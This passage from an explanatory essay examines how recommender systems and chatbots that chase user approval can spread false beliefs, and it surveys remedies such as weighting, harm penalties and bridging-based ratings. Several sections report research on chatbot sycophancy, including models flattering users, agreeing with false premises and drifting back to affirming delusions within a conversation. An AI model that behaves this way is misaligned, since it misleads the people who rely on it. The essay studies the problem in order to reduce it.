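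Random exposure does more harm when most untested items are poor, or when a few could hurt someone, such as a video that promotes a dangerous diet. A site can reduce this risk by choosing at random only among items that have passed a basic check.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects the clicks a site already has by dividing each one by the probability that the user saw the item. Suppose a site shows one article to 10% of its users and another to 50%, and each gets 100 clicks. A simple count ranks them equal. Dividing by 0.1 and 0.5 gives 1,000 clicks for the first and 200 for the second, which estimates how many each would get if everyone saw it.

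This works only if the site knows the probabilities. If it showed the first article mainly to readers it expected to like it, it needs each reader's own probability rather than the overall figure of 10%.

Weighting is also unreliable for items that few people have seen. Suppose the site shows a third article to only ten of its users, and the true click rate is again 10%. Each click now counts as 1,000, so the estimate moves in steps of 10 percentage points. There is a 35% chance that nobody clicks and the estimate is zero, and a 26% chance that the estimate is 20% or more. With 1,000 viewers, the typical error would be about one percentage point. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, but a cap brings back some of the original bias. If an item had no chance of appearing, it has no clicks to weight, and only random exposure can help.

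The same difficulty arises with chatbots. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied this kind of weighting to a health coach's logs to estimate what would happen if the chatbot always used its software tools. The 95% interval for the combined score ran from 0.001 to 0.524, so the score could be almost zero or substantial. In two of four groups of users, always using the tools raised the estimated objective score but lowered satisfaction, compared with never using them. A company that looked only at satisfaction would have turned the tools off for those two groups.

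Random exposure and weighting both estimate what users would click on if every item had an equal chance of being seen, so neither helps when users prefer an inaccurate article.

### A penalty for harm that changes nothing

A company could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the score that its recommender maximises. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, prove that this can have no effect at all. In their model, the recommender never suggests anything harmful, but a user who rejects its suggestions picks something independently, which may be harmful:

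chance of harm = chance of rejecting the suggestions × chance that an independent choice is harmful

If tastes are fixed, the second number is fixed too, and the recommender can reduce harm only by getting more clicks. The policy that maximises clicks is then best, however large the penalty.

The conclusion changes if recommendations alter tastes. Suppose a user rejects the suggestions 20% of the time, and 10% of the user's independent choices are harmful, so the chance of harm is 2%. If more gripping videos are suggested and rejections fall to 10%, the chance of harm should halve to 1%. But if those videos also shift the user's tastes so that 30% of independent choices are harmful, the chance rises to 3%.

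Chee and colleagues tested recommenders that account for such shifts in a simulation built on real film ratings, using parental guidelines to define which films were harmful. These recommenders did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. They were designed on the assumption that users' tastes move towards whatever they choose, and the simulated users behaved that way, so the gain on a real platform would depend on how well the assumption fit its users.

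### Few tests over repeated rounds

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) points out that a bias can return after a one-off correction because the mechanism behind it keeps running. The paper recommends controlling the bias over a long period instead of at every step, and argues that this can also be good for business, for example because new creators stay on a platform where they can find an audience.

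Researchers have seldom checked whether remedies last. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy in simulations with repeated retraining or on live users. Fourteen used only simulations, seven used only live tests and three used both. The review searched a limited set of databases, so it probably missed some work, but it also cites a survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used fixed data without updating the model.

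The 24 studies are also limited by what they measured. Thirteen measured only performance, often as click-through rates, and these included seven of the ten studies with live tests. A rise in clicks can't show that a remedy has corrected the faults of clicks as a measure. Four studies measured only fairness, for example how evenly a system spread its recommendations, and seven measured both. Neither kind of measure shows whether the recommended items were accurate. Regularised retraining, which makes predictions settle in Hardt's model, would be a good candidate for a longer test that also measured accuracy.

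### Getting a chatbot to correct its user

Developers can also change a chatbot's answers without changing the ratings, most easily by giving it an instruction. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested eight variants of Google's Gemini with a short instruction not to agree with false premises, flatter the user or validate unfounded beliefs. Seven of the eight were less sycophantic with this instruction than with an elaborate procedure for reasoning about the answer. The paper suggests that a long procedure gives a model more opportunity to justify agreeing with the user.

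Researchers at UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tried removing the user's opinion from the prompt by first having a model turn the user's statements into questions. For example, "I'm sure sugar makes my son hyper" would become "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" In one version, a separate model did the rewording, and in the other, the same model reworded the statement and answered it. Rewording reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. This doesn't contradict the Gemini result, which compared a short instruction with a long one. A separate model adds cost and delay, and careless rewording could drop important details, such as a diagnosis the parent mentioned.

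These gains may fade in a long conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, had chatbots talk to simulated users with delusional ideas. Telling a model to be honest made it push back, but within a few turns it affirmed the delusion again. The same models criticised the claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, but has not tested this, and most of the experiments used a single model. If the explanation is right, a developer could have another copy of the model check important claims without seeing the conversation.

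Measured reductions in sycophancy also depend on who scores the answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites the concern that researchers typically use an automated judge without checking whether people would find the same answers sycophantic. An instruction that makes a chatbot sound sterner might then improve its score more than its accuracy.

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, neither making the chatbot truthful nor warning users removed the risk of a spiral, so developers may also have to change how the chatbot selects evidence. People revised their beliefs more when Batista and Griffiths gave them random examples, and when a search engine gave them broader results. But a broader selection still has to reflect the strength of the evidence. A chatbot that gave equal space to controlled trials and to stories about birthday parties would mislead users about whether sugar makes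 children hyperactive.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

A company can keep approval as its signal but change whose approval counts. On X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note needs support from people who have tended to disagree in past ratings. X's model treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's generosity, the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, and a score for the note itself. X decides whether to show a note mainly by that score, so approval that a shared viewpoint can explain does little to help the note.

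Suppose 800 raters lean one way and 200 the other. One note gets approval from 80% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller, and a second gets approval from 60% of each. A simple vote favours the first note by 68% to 60%. A rule that scores each note by its approval in the less favourable group favours the second by 60% to 20%. This rule is simpler than X's but similar in spirit.

Chatbot developers could use the same idea by having people from both sides of a dispute rate the same answer. This might stop raters from rewarding agreement, because an answer that merely agrees with one side will annoy the other. Collecting questions from both sides does not have this effect. Getting these ratings would take more work than adding a thumbs-up button, since someone other than the user has to read the answer.

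This approach removes only the biases that divide people. If parents of every political persuasion blame sugar, a false note about it could win broad support. When two groups disagree about a plain fact, an accurate note may fail because one group rejects it, and readers then see no correction.

### Who decides what is true

Overriding users' approval can look paternalistic, and it gives a company more say over what counts as true. How serious these problems are depends on the question. If someone asks for a song to cheer them up, their enjoyment is the right standard. If they ask whether to forgive a partner or how high taxes should be, people who agree on the facts may still disagree, so the company has no expert answer to substitute for the user's. But experts can check the answer to a factual question, such as whether sugar makes children hyperactive.

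Many questions mix these kinds. A parent who asks whether to cut down on their child's sugar may be thinking of hyperactivity, teeth and arguments at the dinner table. A chatbot can correct the belief that sugar causes hyperactivity and still leave the decision to the parent.

*Delusion Is Not a Bug*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that detecting false statements misses much of the problem with delusions, because a delusion is a conviction that gives a person's life stable meaning under uncertainty. This is a good reason to take care with people in distress, but it has little bearing on most everyday misconceptions.

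The worry about companies judging truth is more serious, because even a fairly accurate system can make many wrong corrections. Suppose users state 10,000 beliefs and 5% are false. A chatbot that spots 90% of the false ones and wrongly objects to 5% of the true ones will make 450 justified corrections and 475 wrong ones. It may also make the same mistake with every user. Companies therefore have good reason to correct users only when the evidence is strong, and to show that evidence so that users can dispute it.

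But a company that goes by approval is not neutral, because it still chooses what users see by a rule that favours what they already believe. Users may also want to be corrected. The shoppers studied by Liang and colleagues rated the more honest chatbot almost the same as the other at first, but much higher after learning the outcome.

The evidence on personal conflicts is less encouraging, since Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted and preferred replies that took their side. But those participants never learned whether the advice was good, and someone can dislike a particular correction and still want a chatbot that corrects them. A company could ask users in advance whether they want to hear when the evidence is against them. What people say when calm is probably a better guide to what they want than a thumbs-down in the middle of an argument, although those who already firmly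 hold a false belief may be the most likely to say no.
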